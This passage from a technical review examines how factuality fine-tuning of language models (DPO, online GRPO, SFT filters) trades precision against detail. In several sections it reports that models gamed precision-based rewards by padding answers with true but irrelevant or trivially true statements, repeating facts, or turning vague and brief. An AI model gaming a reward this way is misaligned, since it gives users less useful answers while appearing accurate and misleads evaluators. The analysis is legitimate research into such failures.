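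Much of that gain comes from the changed SFT stage. With it, training on helpfulness pairs alone reached 46.3% precision, and adding the factuality pairs contributed the last 1.6 points. With ordinary SFT, adding the factuality pairs raised precision by 2.6 points. The untuned 70B model, given five example biographies in its prompt, was more precise than any of the tuned models, at 53.1%. Its biographies also contained the fewest claims, with 15.3 true and 13.5 false.

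In another comparison, precision rose while detail fell. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs from all instructions instead of only those that needed facts, precision on biographies rose from about 45% to 46.8%. But the number of true claims fell from 23.7 to 21.7, and the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### Longer answers with fewer claims

Lin and colleagues also report average answer length on Alpaca Eval, the biographies, and two other sets, Alpaca Fact and FAVA. Alpaca Fact contains the 241 Alpaca Eval instructions that need facts, and FAVA contains 141 knowledge-heavy instructions from other sources. Lin and colleagues give no unit for length, but it is almost certainly characters, because their sample biographies are roughly 1,000 characters long.

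| Training | Alpaca Eval | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 897 | 1,221 | 969 | 912 |
| SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 1,470 | 1,494 | 1,586 | 1,540 |
| SFT, then factuality pairs | 1,160 | 1,166 | 1,192 | 1,104 |
| SFT, then both | 1,474 | 1,395 | 1,528 | 1,422 |

Training on factuality pairs alone shortened biographies by less than 5% and lengthened answers on the other three sets by 21–29%. The lengths show no sign of a confound outside biographies.

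On Alpaca Fact, the average answer grew by 23%, but its claims fell from 45.7 to 36.5. On FAVA, answers grew by 21% and claims fell from 47.0 to 35.9. Claims per 1,000 characters dropped by more than a third on both sets. Matching answers on length alone would not have revealed the drop in claims.

Most of the missing claims were false. On Alpaca Fact, true claims rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.5, while false ones fell from 29.0 to 19.0. On FAVA, true claims fell from 21.2 to 20.0 and false ones from 25.8 to 15.9. Part of the drop may also come from fewer repetitive lists. When Lin and colleagues asked the SFT model for actors who had started on Broadway, it listed bare names and then repeated the same few actors named John until it reached the length limit. Such lists make many claims in little text, so a model that stops producing them will make fewer claims without becoming less informative.

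### A win rate in place of the length penalty

Lin and colleagues left out FActScore's penalty for answers with fewer than ten facts because they assumed the win rate on Alpaca Eval would reveal answers with too little detail. The penalty would have made little difference, since the generated biographies averaged over 40 claims after DPO.

The win rate is a weak substitute for a measure of detail. It covers general instructions, while the main factuality results are for biographies, so a model could cut its biographies in half without changing its win rate. The win rates of the four models in the length table (27.1%, 50.0%, 40.8% and 51.7%) also rise with the length of their Alpaca Eval answers. This comparison of four models cannot show whether GPT-4 rewarded useful detail or length itself. A high win rate also doesn't indicate that the detail is accurate. Llama-2-Chat 70B had the highest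 win rate, 66.2%, but on average 43.6 of the 67.0 claims in its biographies were false.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced FLAME's factuality gain but not its win rate. Their version won 37.7% of comparisons, while the original won 51.2%.

### When less detail is the right answer

Average results may not show where a model leaves out details. Lin and colleagues give example answers about Marianne McAndrew, an actress with little presence on Wikipedia. The model trained on helpfulness pairs wrote ten numbered points, including two husbands' names and the years of both marriages, and got many details wrong. Full FLAME wrote a less detailed biography, which mentions only that McAndrew was married twice and had two children. It still made errors, such as dating the film *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964, five years too early. Asked about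 Ji Sung, a famous South Korean actor, both models gave detailed and mostly correct answers.

Giving less detail about McAndrew is sensible if the model would otherwise have invented it, but the same brevity about Ji Sung would have left out accurate information. Whether a claim is worth including depends on how likely it is to be true and on how much worse a false claim is than a missing one.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama-2 7B by reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. A claim with probability p of being true adds 2p − 3(1 − p) to the expected reward, which is positive only if p is above 0.6. This reward therefore encourages adding a claim that is 90% likely to be true to an answer that is already 95% accurate, whereas ranking by precision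 would discourage it.

With the same weights, FactTune's maximum-confidence variant of Llama-1 scores 12.2 per biography, and the model with only SFT scores 2 × 13.54 − 3 × 6.54 = 7.5, even though F1@20 ranked the maximum-confidence variant lower. That variant made 3.8 fewer true claims and 4.1 fewer false ones, so it scores higher once false claims are weighted about as heavily as true ones. The FActScore variant is still better on either measure, scoring 17.8 with these weights. All the 70B models in the FLAME results score below zero, the score an empty answer would get. A user who weighed errors this heavily would want those models to write far shorter biographies or none.

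Kang and colleagues used the reward to test a broader idea. If a model lacks the knowledge to fit a training example, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such examples usually have. It then gives that kind of answer whenever a question is unfamiliar. In one experiment, they trained a model on multiple-choice questions and made B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar one. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C.

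This idea fits the FLAME pilot. The Wikipedia-aided biographies gave confident detail about obscure people, and the tuned model did the same for people it did not know. The idea also suggests a remedy, which is to train the model to say less about unfamiliar subjects.

Kang and colleagues needed a less resource-intensive substitute for FActScore during training, so they trained a reward model to predict the scores of biographies and of film and book plots. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers gave high scores to unfamiliar material it could not check. One trained on Llama-2 7B's own answers did not, because that model's answers on unfamiliar subjects had mostly received low scores. Training with the second reward model raised the share of true facts from 47% after SFT to 64% for biographies, and from 45% to 80% for plots. Training with the first raised it to only 53% and 54%. At every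 level of familiarity, the model trained with the second reward model stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones.

Their printed examples still become less informative as the subject becomes less familiar. For the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a town, two sisters and the actresses who play them. The tuned model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. This removed an error, since the SFT model had called Bette Davis's character Susanna instead of Libby, but it also removed the correct name of Lillian Gish's character, Sarah.

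A further experiment on trivia questions shows that a model must be trained to give brief answers specifically to unfamiliar questions if it is to be brief only where it should be. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the tuned model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to training questions at random, the model gave the reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

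Short chosen answers in factuality pairs may work the same way. The model can learn to say less about obscure people if short answers win mainly for them, but it is more likely to shorten every biography if short answers win about equally often for everyone. Testing this requires true-claim counts broken down by how well known each person is, like those Kang and colleagues provide. FactTune's averages cover only well-known people, and the evidence for FLAME is the contrast between McAndrew and Ji Sung.

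## Pairs matched on length, and a reward for detail and relevance: Chen et al.

Chen and colleagues directly limited how much the two answers in a pair could differ in length, which FLAME's helpfulness filter did not do, and trained a model on the resulting pairs with DPO. They also trained a model online, using a reward function to score each new answer the model wrote during training. Besides precision, the reward could include the number of true claims and a judge's opinion of the whole answer. Chen and colleagues released the work in August 2025, presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 and revised it that July.

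Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning models make more factual errors than comparable non-reasoning models. On six sets of fact-seeking prompts, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B.

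### One pair from ten answers

Chen and colleagues first tried to select fact-seeking questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the language model they used to select them made too many mistakes. They instead had Llama 4 write about 7,000 questions, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. They used 3,000 for SFT and 4,000 for DPO and the online training.

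The base model wrote ten answers to each question, and VeriScore measured their precision. For SFT, the most precise answer became the target, whatever its length. For DPO, Chen and colleagues looked for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r that met two conditions:

precision(c) − precision(r) > 0.1

|1 − length(c)/length(r)| ≤ 0.1

Chen et al. therefore required the chosen answer to be between 90% and 110% as long as the rejected one. If several pairs qualified, they kept the one with the widest precision gap, and if none did, they dropped the question. The released data contain 3,706 pairs, so more than nine in ten questions yielded a pair.

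Here is the filter at work on six invented answers to one question:

| Answer | Words | True claims (S) | All claims (T) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 200 | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 205 | 15 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 215 | 11 | 12 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 300 | 18 | 36 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 310 | 20 | 36 | 0.56 |

The widest gap is between answers 1 and 5, but answer 1 is 60% shorter, so that pair fails the length condition. Only four of the fifteen possible pairs meet it: 2 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The gap between 5 and 6 is too small. Of the other three pairs, answers 3 and 4 have the widest gap, 0.32, so answer 4 becomes the chosen answer and answer 3 the rejected one.

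### What length matching lets through

The chosen answer in this example is slightly longer than the rejected one, so the pair does not train a model to be brief. But the chosen answer makes 12 claims, compared with 25 in the rejected answer, and has four fewer true claims. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to state fewer facts in the same number of words.

The filter also lets through pairs in which the chosen answer is vaguer. The prompt that Chen and colleagues used to generate the answers demonstrates vagueness in its two worked examples. In the one about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 in Chicago, the reasoning leaves unresolved whether two or six people died at a rally the day before, and concludes that the answer should mention only "multiple casualties". The other, about the Pech Merle cave in France, leaves out the names of the teenagers who discovered it. The prompt also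 asks for as many specific details as possible, so the ten answers probably differ in how often they replace a detail that might be wrong with a vaguer one. At the same length, the more cautious answers will tend to have higher factual precision.

The 10% tolerance still allows a length confound. Every pair would pass the filter even if every chosen answer were 5% shorter than its partner, and DPO exaggerated length gaps of only 5% and 8% in Park and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues do not report the average lengths or claim counts of their chosen and rejected answers.

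It is also unclear whether they measured the whole response or only the answer. In their notation, a response includes both the reasoning and the answer. If the filter compared whole responses, it could pair a 150-word answer with a 200-word answer when each followed 400 words of reasoning, because the shorter response (550 words) would be 92% as long as the longer one (600 words).

### More true claims, less helpful answers

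The next table gives averages over the six prompt sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the base model's.

| Model | Precision | True claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| SFT on the most precise of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

SFT raised precision by 11 points but reduced the number of true claims by a quarter. This is expected when answers are selected by precision alone, since the most precise of ten is often short. DPO raised precision by another 12 points and brought the number of true claims back to slightly above the base model's level. The DPO model is therefore better than the base model on both precision and detail, yet GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers in more than 60% of comparisons.

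The win rate evidently doesn't measure the number of true claims, because the SFT model produced a quarter fewer of them and still won half its comparisons. It doesn't track accuracy either, since GPT-4o preferred QwQ-32B's answers to Qwen-2.5-32B's 68% of the time, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower.

The results for each prompt set offer a clue to what went wrong with DPO.

| Prompt set | Precision, base → DPO | True claims, base → DPO | Win rate of DPO |
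|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.7% | 36.8 → 32.4 | 47.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.5% | 30.7 → 26.6 | 33.7% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.2% | 30.7 → 33.9 | 32.5% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 46.6% | 10.3 → 12.1 | 48.3% |
| FACTORY, hard questions | 22.2% → 50.9% | 7.8 → 16.4 | 30.1% |
| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3% → 79.7% | 28.3 → 33.0 | 35.0% |

The number of true claims rose most on the hard FACTORY questions, where it more than doubled, but the win rate there was the lowest. The training answers came from the base model, so DPO is unlikely to have taught the model many new facts. The model may have learned to use facts it already had, but then the win rate should have been higher. More likely, it filled its answers with safe statements about the general subject. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues print no answers from the DPO model.

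(The six printed counts for the base model average 24.1, not 23.5. FAVA and AlpacaFact have the same count, 30.7, which may be a copying error.)

### The missing comparison with unfiltered pairs

Chen and colleagues write that the length condition helped prevent the model from learning brevity, but they give no numbers to support this. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes a DPO model trained on pairs without the length condition, so its effect is unmeasured. The number of true claims rose from 17.5 with SFT to 25.7 with DPO, but the length condition is only one of many differences between those two stages.

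Other studies suggest that DPO can preserve detail without a filter. FactTune's models gained true claims from unmatched pairs in some cases, and so did the models in *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan et al., 2024), which also used pairs of biographies of famous people ranked by FActScore. In a test on only 44 people, DPO raised the number of true claims per biography from 27.4 to 29.2 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 33.9 to 35.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lu and colleagues, however, produced a collapse by training on pairs whose chosen answer was always the shorter one. A filter should matter most when the unfiltered pairs come close to that extreme, but nobody has published how often the chosen answer is the shorter one in Chen et al.'s unfiltered data.

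Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same filter in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They sampled eight answers per prompt from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and paired the two with the largest precision gap and a length difference below 10%. DPO raised average precision on two long-form test sets from 38.1% to 46.6%, while the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell only from 54.7 to 53.0.

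This loss is much smaller than the drop to 37.8%, but the two results are hard to compare. AlpacaEval contains many prompts that have little to do with facts, and it compares each model with a fixed baseline. The Llama model was compared with its own untuned version on fact-seeking questions, and its precision also rose far more. This team, too, reports only the filtered version of DPO.

### Wider gaps and more pairs

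Pairs with the widest gap in precision brought no reliable benefit when Yuan and colleagues tested them, although a larger gap might be expected to give a clearer training signal. They sorted their pairs into three equal-sized groups, with gaps of up to 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and above 0.2, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on each group with DPO. The middle group consistently did best on prompts other than biographies.

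Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of pairs. As they added pairs, performance on biographies and on FAVA's open-ended questions levelled off early, while accuracy on short factual questions fell sharply. They suggest this is partly because the labels come from a verifier that compares answers with an outside source, which may not match what the model already knows, and training can only draw on what the model knows.

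Chance is another possible reason, since luck alone can produce a wide gap between two answers. At 56% precision, close to the SFT model's, the best and worst of ten equally reliable 30-claim answers will differ by about 28 points on average, so a threshold of 0.1 does little to exclude such pairs. Yuan and colleagues did not match the answers, so their groups may also have differed in length.

Research on general preference data supports the same conclusion. *AIR* (2025) sorted pairs by the difference between two quality scores and trained a model on each group. Training on differences of 2 or 3 gave results 1.3 points better on average than training on smaller differences, and 5.4 points better than training on larger ones.

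*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) got better results with a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean score than with the worst answer available. That finding has limited bearing on Chen and colleagues' recipe. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of ten is only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so ten samples rarely contain an answer that is too extreme.

### Pairs about a single fact

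Yuan and colleagues' main proposal avoids differences in claim count by making each pair about a single claim. They extract claims from the biographies and ask the model several times whether each one is true. They keep only the claims on which its verdicts conflict, using a right verdict as the chosen answer and a wrong one as the rejected answer. They made 2,063 of these "atomic" pairs for each model and mixed them with the biography pairs.

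The table gives the results for DPO. The last column is accuracy on questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. (He received the prize for 1921.)

| Model and training pairs | Precision, biographies | True claims, biographies | True claims, FAVA | False-premise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, untuned | 82.1% | 27.4 | 18.5 | 23.0% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 87.4% | 29.2 | 19.1 | 36.2% |
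| Llama-2, biographies and atomic | 88.1% | 28.2 | 18.9 | 39.0% |
| Llama-3, untuned | 86.4% | 33.9 | 27.0 | 82.9% |
| Llama-3, biographies | 91.9% | 35.8 | 29.2 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3, biographies and atomic | 90.7% | 35.2 | 25.4 | 67.3% |

The atomic pairs helped most on false-premise questions, where they recovered part of the accuracy that Llama-3 had lost. But both models made slightly fewer true claims with these pairs than without them, and Llama-3 made almost four fewer per answer on FAVA. Removing the claim-count difference from some pairs therefore does not guarantee fuller answers.

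Yuan and colleagues also considered whether biography training had taught the models to write vague praise when answering other questions. They compared each word fragment in the tuned model's answers with the untuned model's predictions. Fewer than a third as many fragments had shifted on FAVA as on biographies, so they concluded that training had changed answers outside biographies too little, rather than too much. But their test measures how much of the text changed, and a few changed words can make a claim vague.

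### A reward for each new answer

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers that the model wrote before training. For the online model, Chen and colleagues used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes four answers to a question, and a reward function scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The updated model answers the next question, so the training data change as the model changes.

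Their reward for an answer with S true claims out of T is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W.

The first term is close to precision, and the added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rises with the number of true claims, but each additional one adds less. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the base model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

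The original VeriScore software needs about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for this, so Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. The judge is the base model, which first writes its own answer and then compares the two answers. Its instructions tell it to ignore length and allow it to ignore factuality, so W adds no check on whether claims are true.

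The added 1 also gives the answer with more claims a higher score when precision is equal. Amatya and colleagues show this by rewriting the first term as precision multiplied by T/(T + 1). This factor is 0.83 for 5 claims, 0.95 for 20 and 0.98 for 40, so it matters mainly for short answers. Answer A from the earlier example has 5 true claims out of 5, so its plain precision is 1.0, which no further claim can raise. Under the new formula it scores 5/6, or 0.83, and another claim raises the expected score if it is more than 83% likely to be true.

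Answer B, with 16 true claims out of 20, scores 16/21, or 0.76. Whether it can overtake A depends on the two weights:

| Setting | Answer A | Answer B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 | A |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.79 | A |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | B |
| λ = 0, and the judge prefers only B (μ = 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.86 | B |

With natural logarithms, the detail term is λ · 1.79 for A and λ · 2.83 for B. B overtakes A when this difference exceeds A's lead of 0.071, which requires λ above 0.071/1.04, or about 0.07. Chen and colleagues tested λ at 0.01 and 0.1, one on each side of this threshold. A win for B from the judge also reverses the order, even with no reward for detail.

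### Six versions of the reward

The next table compares the base model with five models trained online under different weights. The figures are averages over the six prompt sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
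| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues chose the model trained on precision and relevance as their main result. Although its reward has no separate term for detail, the model made 23% more true claims than the base model and half as many false ones.

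The result for the model trained on precision alone is more surprising. Chen and colleagues warn that training on such a reward leads a model to write much shorter answers, but this model's number of true claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The added 1 can explain only a small part of that increase, because an answer that grows from 30 to 40 claims at the same precision gains less than 1% in reward.

A better explanation is that a model can raise its precision either by leaving out false claims, which it must first identify, or by adding claims that are almost certainly true. Suppose an answer has 17 true claims out of 31, so that its first term is 17/32, or 0.53. If the model adds 20 safe statements, the term rises to 37/52, or 0.71, although all 14 errors remain. In general, a new claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is above the term's current value, S/(T + 1).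 If a model starts out with many errors, that value is low enough for almost any commonplace to raise the score. The answer then contains more true claims, but a judge who wanted the question answered likes it less.

The model trained on precision and detail fits this account well. Compared with the precision-only model, it made 8.3 more true claims per answer and 0.4 more false ones, so about 95% of the net increase was true. A model's claims about a subject usually become less reliable as it adds more, because it has learned a limited number of facts. The high share of true claims therefore suggests that the additions were general statements, which is what Chen and colleagues found when they read the answers. The win rate fell to 36.9%, close to that of the DPO model.

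### The answer about Leon Wildes

Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. When they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer did not mention Wildes's defense of John Lennon against deportation, for which he is best known.

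Suppose the answer made 31 claims, all true, and only one was about Wildes. The first term of the reward would be 31/32, or 0.97. A short answer with five true claims about his life would get 0.83. Raising λ would widen the difference, because the detail term counts true claims regardless of subject.

The relevance term is meant to correct this, but at μ = 0.1 it adds only 0.1 to the score. The short answer's score rises to 0.93 if the judge prefers it, which is still below 0.97. With λ at 0, an answer with only true claims about Wildes would need at least seven of them, plus the judge's preference, to score higher.

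In practice, the small weight was enough to change the average result. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but lowered the number of true claims by one per answer and precision by 1.6 points. The number of true claims barely changed, so the model must have either replaced much of the material the judge disliked with other true claims or presented similar facts in a way the judge preferred. It is impossible to tell which from VeriScore's counts.

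The ablations also help separate the effect of online training from the effect of the reward. The main online model and the DPO model have nearly the same precision, 68.1% and 67.8%, but their win rates differ by 16.6 points. Online training on precision alone accounts for 5.7 of those points, and adding the relevance term accounts for the other 10.9. This comparison is rough because the methods differ in more than when the answers are generated.

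The final win rate is imperfect evidence of helpfulness, because W rewards the model for beating the base model according to a judge, and the evaluation measures almost the same thing. Chen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the judge for training and GPT-4o for evaluation, so the model did not simply learn the quirks of one judge. It could still have learned a style that both prefer. The win rate also varied, from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on the hard FACTORY questions, the only set on which the main model lost more often than it won.

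### The price of a guess

Increasing λ, the weight on detail, raises the expected reward for guessing. Suppose an answer has 29 true claims out of 40, about the average for the main model. With λ at 0, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim has at least a 71% chance of being true. With λ at 0.1, the threshold drops to 62%.

The model with the heavier weight made more false claims, 17.0 against 10.8, but it also made 15.2 more true ones. About 71% of the net increase was true, almost the same share as in the main model's answers. The detail term therefore added a lot of text without lowering average accuracy, but the win rate fell by 8.7 points. The model again seems to have found extra claims that were easy to get right but of limited interest to the person asking. A trainer would need a list of the facts a question calls for in order to reward them.

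Chen and colleagues regard the main model and the one with λ = 0.01 as reasonable choices for different users. The λ = 0.01 model makes as many claims as the base model, 45.6 per answer, but 32.8 of them are true, compared with 23.5 for the base model. This is the study's clearest case of a model becoming more accurate without making fewer claims. However, Chen and colleagues used only automatic scores, with no human evaluation, and Amatya and colleagues saw no gain in detail when they retrained the method with about a tenth of the steps.

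### Bellevue Hospital, before and after

Chen and colleagues print one pair of full answers to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The base model's answer contains many invented details. It names the wrong founder, gives precise figures for beds and annual emergency visits, and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital.

The main model's answer is far more accurate and includes facts that the base model left out, such as the street address and the hospital's role in the history of insulin coma therapy. But it gives both the address and the founding in 1736 twice. It also says that the hospital offers a broad range of medical specialties and is easily accessible to a large population. The base model invented a figure for emergency visits, while the main model writes only that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city.

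That last change is sensible if the model cannot reliably give the correct number. But the repetitions can raise the number of true claims without adding information, as in FactTune's biography of Greta Gerwig.

### A reward for making no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B online with a VeriScore reward and met the same problem. Average precision on long answers rose from 38.1% to 59.4%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They report that models exploited the reward by including true but irrelevant information or by replacing informative details with high-level statements that were trivially true. Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, instead of the share it supported, also led to less relevant answers.

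Chen, Asai and colleagues propose a simpler reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A single false claim makes the reward zero, so adding true filler cannot compensate for an error. Precision rose to 62.5%, and the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

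In principle, this reward favours brevity more strongly than a precision reward does, because a short answer is much more likely than a long one to be free of errors. A penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour works against this. In a separate test, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a weak penalty, the model could get the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. With a penalty three times as strong, the answers stayed informative.

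## Training data with equal numbers of claims: the Curious Case study

Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, matched training texts on the number of claims, whereas Chen and colleagues matched paired answers on length. Newman and colleagues used SFT rather than preference pairs, but their control is relevant to pairs because a model can learn brevity from either kind of data. They also trained a model on randomly chosen claims, which gives an estimate of how much precision a model gains just by saying less.

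### Two sources, two filters and one cap

The training texts covered 7,207 people, 2,257 books and films, and 500 medical terms. They came from Wikipedia and from the model itself, which wrote ten answers per subject. A language model split each text into claims, a filter removed some of them, and Llama 3 8B joined the rest into a new paragraph. If no claims remained, a refusal replaced the paragraph.

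The external filter was MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that compares a claim with the subject's Wikipedia article. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden state (the numbers its layers compute) at the claim's last token to estimate the probability that the claim is supported. Newman and colleagues trained the probe on MiniCheck's verdicts for a separate set of subjects.

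The probe rejects more claims than MiniCheck, so texts filtered with it would normally be shorter. To prevent this, Newman and colleagues capped all versions of a text at p claims, where p is the smallest number left by any combination of source and filter. Suppose a Wikipedia text has 25 claims, of which the probe accepts 14, and the model's own biography has 40, of which MiniCheck accepts 12 and the probe accepts 8. Then p is 8, so the filtered versions keep their 8 highest-scoring claims and the unfiltered Wikipedia version keeps its first 8.

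### Half of the gain with randomly chosen claims

The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on biographies of 932 other people. The last column is an estimate from the other three and counts a refusal as zero true claims.

| Training text | Precision | Claims per answer | Refusals | True claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.5 |
| Wikipedia, unfiltered | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4.1 |
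| Wikipedia, probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% | 4.8 |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 4.8 |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 5.6 |
| Own answers, probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 |

The random version keeps p claims from the model's own answer without checking whether they are true. It raised precision by 24 points, about half of the probe's 47-point gain. The remaining 23 points depend on which claims the filter keeps.

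The random version still reflects factual accuracy to some extent, because p comes from the filters. If a filter rejects everything in a text about an obscure person, p is zero and the random version presumably becomes a refusal too. Texts are longer for people the model describes more accurately. The random version can therefore teach a model to write less about people it describes less accurately, which is useful. Its gain also includes any effect of imitating paragraphs that Llama 3 wrote.

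Refusals can explain at most half of the random version's 24-point gain. Even if the untuned model had scored zero on everyone the tuned model refused to describe, leaving those people out would raise average precision only from 29.6% to about 41%. The rest of the gain most likely comes from the shorter answers.

### The same estimate for other models and subjects

The half does not hold everywhere. The next table repeats the calculation for all three models and all three kinds of subject.

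| Model and subject | Untuned | Random claims | Probe | Share of gain with random claims | Refusals with random claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6% | 53.4% | 76.6% | 51% | 28.5% |
| Gemma, biographies | 25.5% | 43.3% | 62.1% | 49% | 47.9% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 31.6% | 42.2% | 65.9% | 31% | 5.6% |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 67% | 66.5% |
| Gemma, plots | 28.7% | 34.5% | 52.3% | 25% | 10.5% |
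| Llama-2, plots | 47.4% | 50.5% | 59.2% | 26% | 11.4% |
| Mistral, medical terms | 34.6% | 41.1% | 68.8% | 19% | 5.5% |
| Gemma, medical terms | 43.6% | 47.9% | 60.7% | 25% | 14.0% |
| Llama-2, medical terms | 33.2% | 41.2% | 65.1% | 25% | 9.1% |

The median share is about a quarter. The share reaches roughly half or more only in the three settings where the random version refused over a quarter of the prompts. The highest share, 67%, is the least reliable because the random version in that setting refused twice as often as the model trained with the probe.

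Where refusals were rare, precision rose only modestly even when answers lost most of their claims. Mistral's answers on medical terms shrank from 66.4 claims to 12.7, and precision rose by 6.5 points. Shorter answers can even be less precise. When Llama-2 was trained on unfiltered Wikipedia plots, its answers shrank from 21.1 claims to 9.8, and precision fell from 47.4% to 25.8%. This fits the FLAME pilot, in which training on texts full of facts new to the model led it to hallucinate.

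After Mistral was trained on probe-filtered biographies, its precision on plot summaries rose from 13.6% to 59.7%, while the number of claims per answer stayed at 10.0. The tuned model refused only 2.5% of the time. However, the untuned score is oddly low next to Llama-2's 47.4%, so the training may partly have fixed a problem with how Mistral wrote its summaries.

In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) tested training a model to prefer short answers, without any information about truth. They sampled 30 answers per prompt from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and marked the shortest as chosen and a random one as rejected. After DPO, biographies averaged 10.6 claims instead of 85.3, but precision barely changed, from 42.9% to 42.8%. By default, FActScore penalises answers with ten claims or fewer, which may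 have hidden a small gain. Their main method, which instead favours statements that recur across the 30 answers, reached 51.8% precision with an average of 67.1 claims.

### A fair comparison between short answers

Matching claim counts across the training sets lets Newman and colleagues compare the filters fairly, but the tuned models still generate less text than the untuned one. In SFT, a model learns the length of the texts it imitates, and all of these texts were short.

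On Mistral's biographies, the probe reduced false claims from about 44 per prompt to fewer than 2, but true claims also fell by more than two thirds. F1@20, calculated from the average counts and counting refusals as zero, drops from 0.44 to 0.37. A score using Kang and colleagues' weights of +2 for a true fact and −3 for a false one rises from about −95 to +6. The tuned model is better for a reader who wants to avoid errors, but worse for one who wants 20 facts and can check them.

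Texts with equal numbers of claims can also differ in how vague those claims are. According to the appendix of *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, MiniCheck supported only 64–86% of the claims in the probe's training texts, yet models trained on those texts were more precise than models trained on texts that MiniCheck fully supported. The claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less specific. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, they included statements that he published books and was born in Germany, while those that only MiniCheck accepted included his profession and his professorship at Halle. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from safer claims rather than better knowledge.

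The tuned model's answers were vaguer too. Two people rated 100 of Mistral's biographies for detail without considering accuracy, and both gave the top score to only 37%. Seventeen were refusals. One of the lowest-rated answers states only that the physicist Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work", which an extractor can count as two true claims.

### What a claim-matched pair would look like

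In a preference pair, the relevant difference is between the chosen and rejected answers. Matching them does not require shortening both. A claim-matched version of the filter that Chen and colleagues used would keep the minimum gap in precision and add the condition

|1 − T(c)/T(r)| ≤ 0.1,

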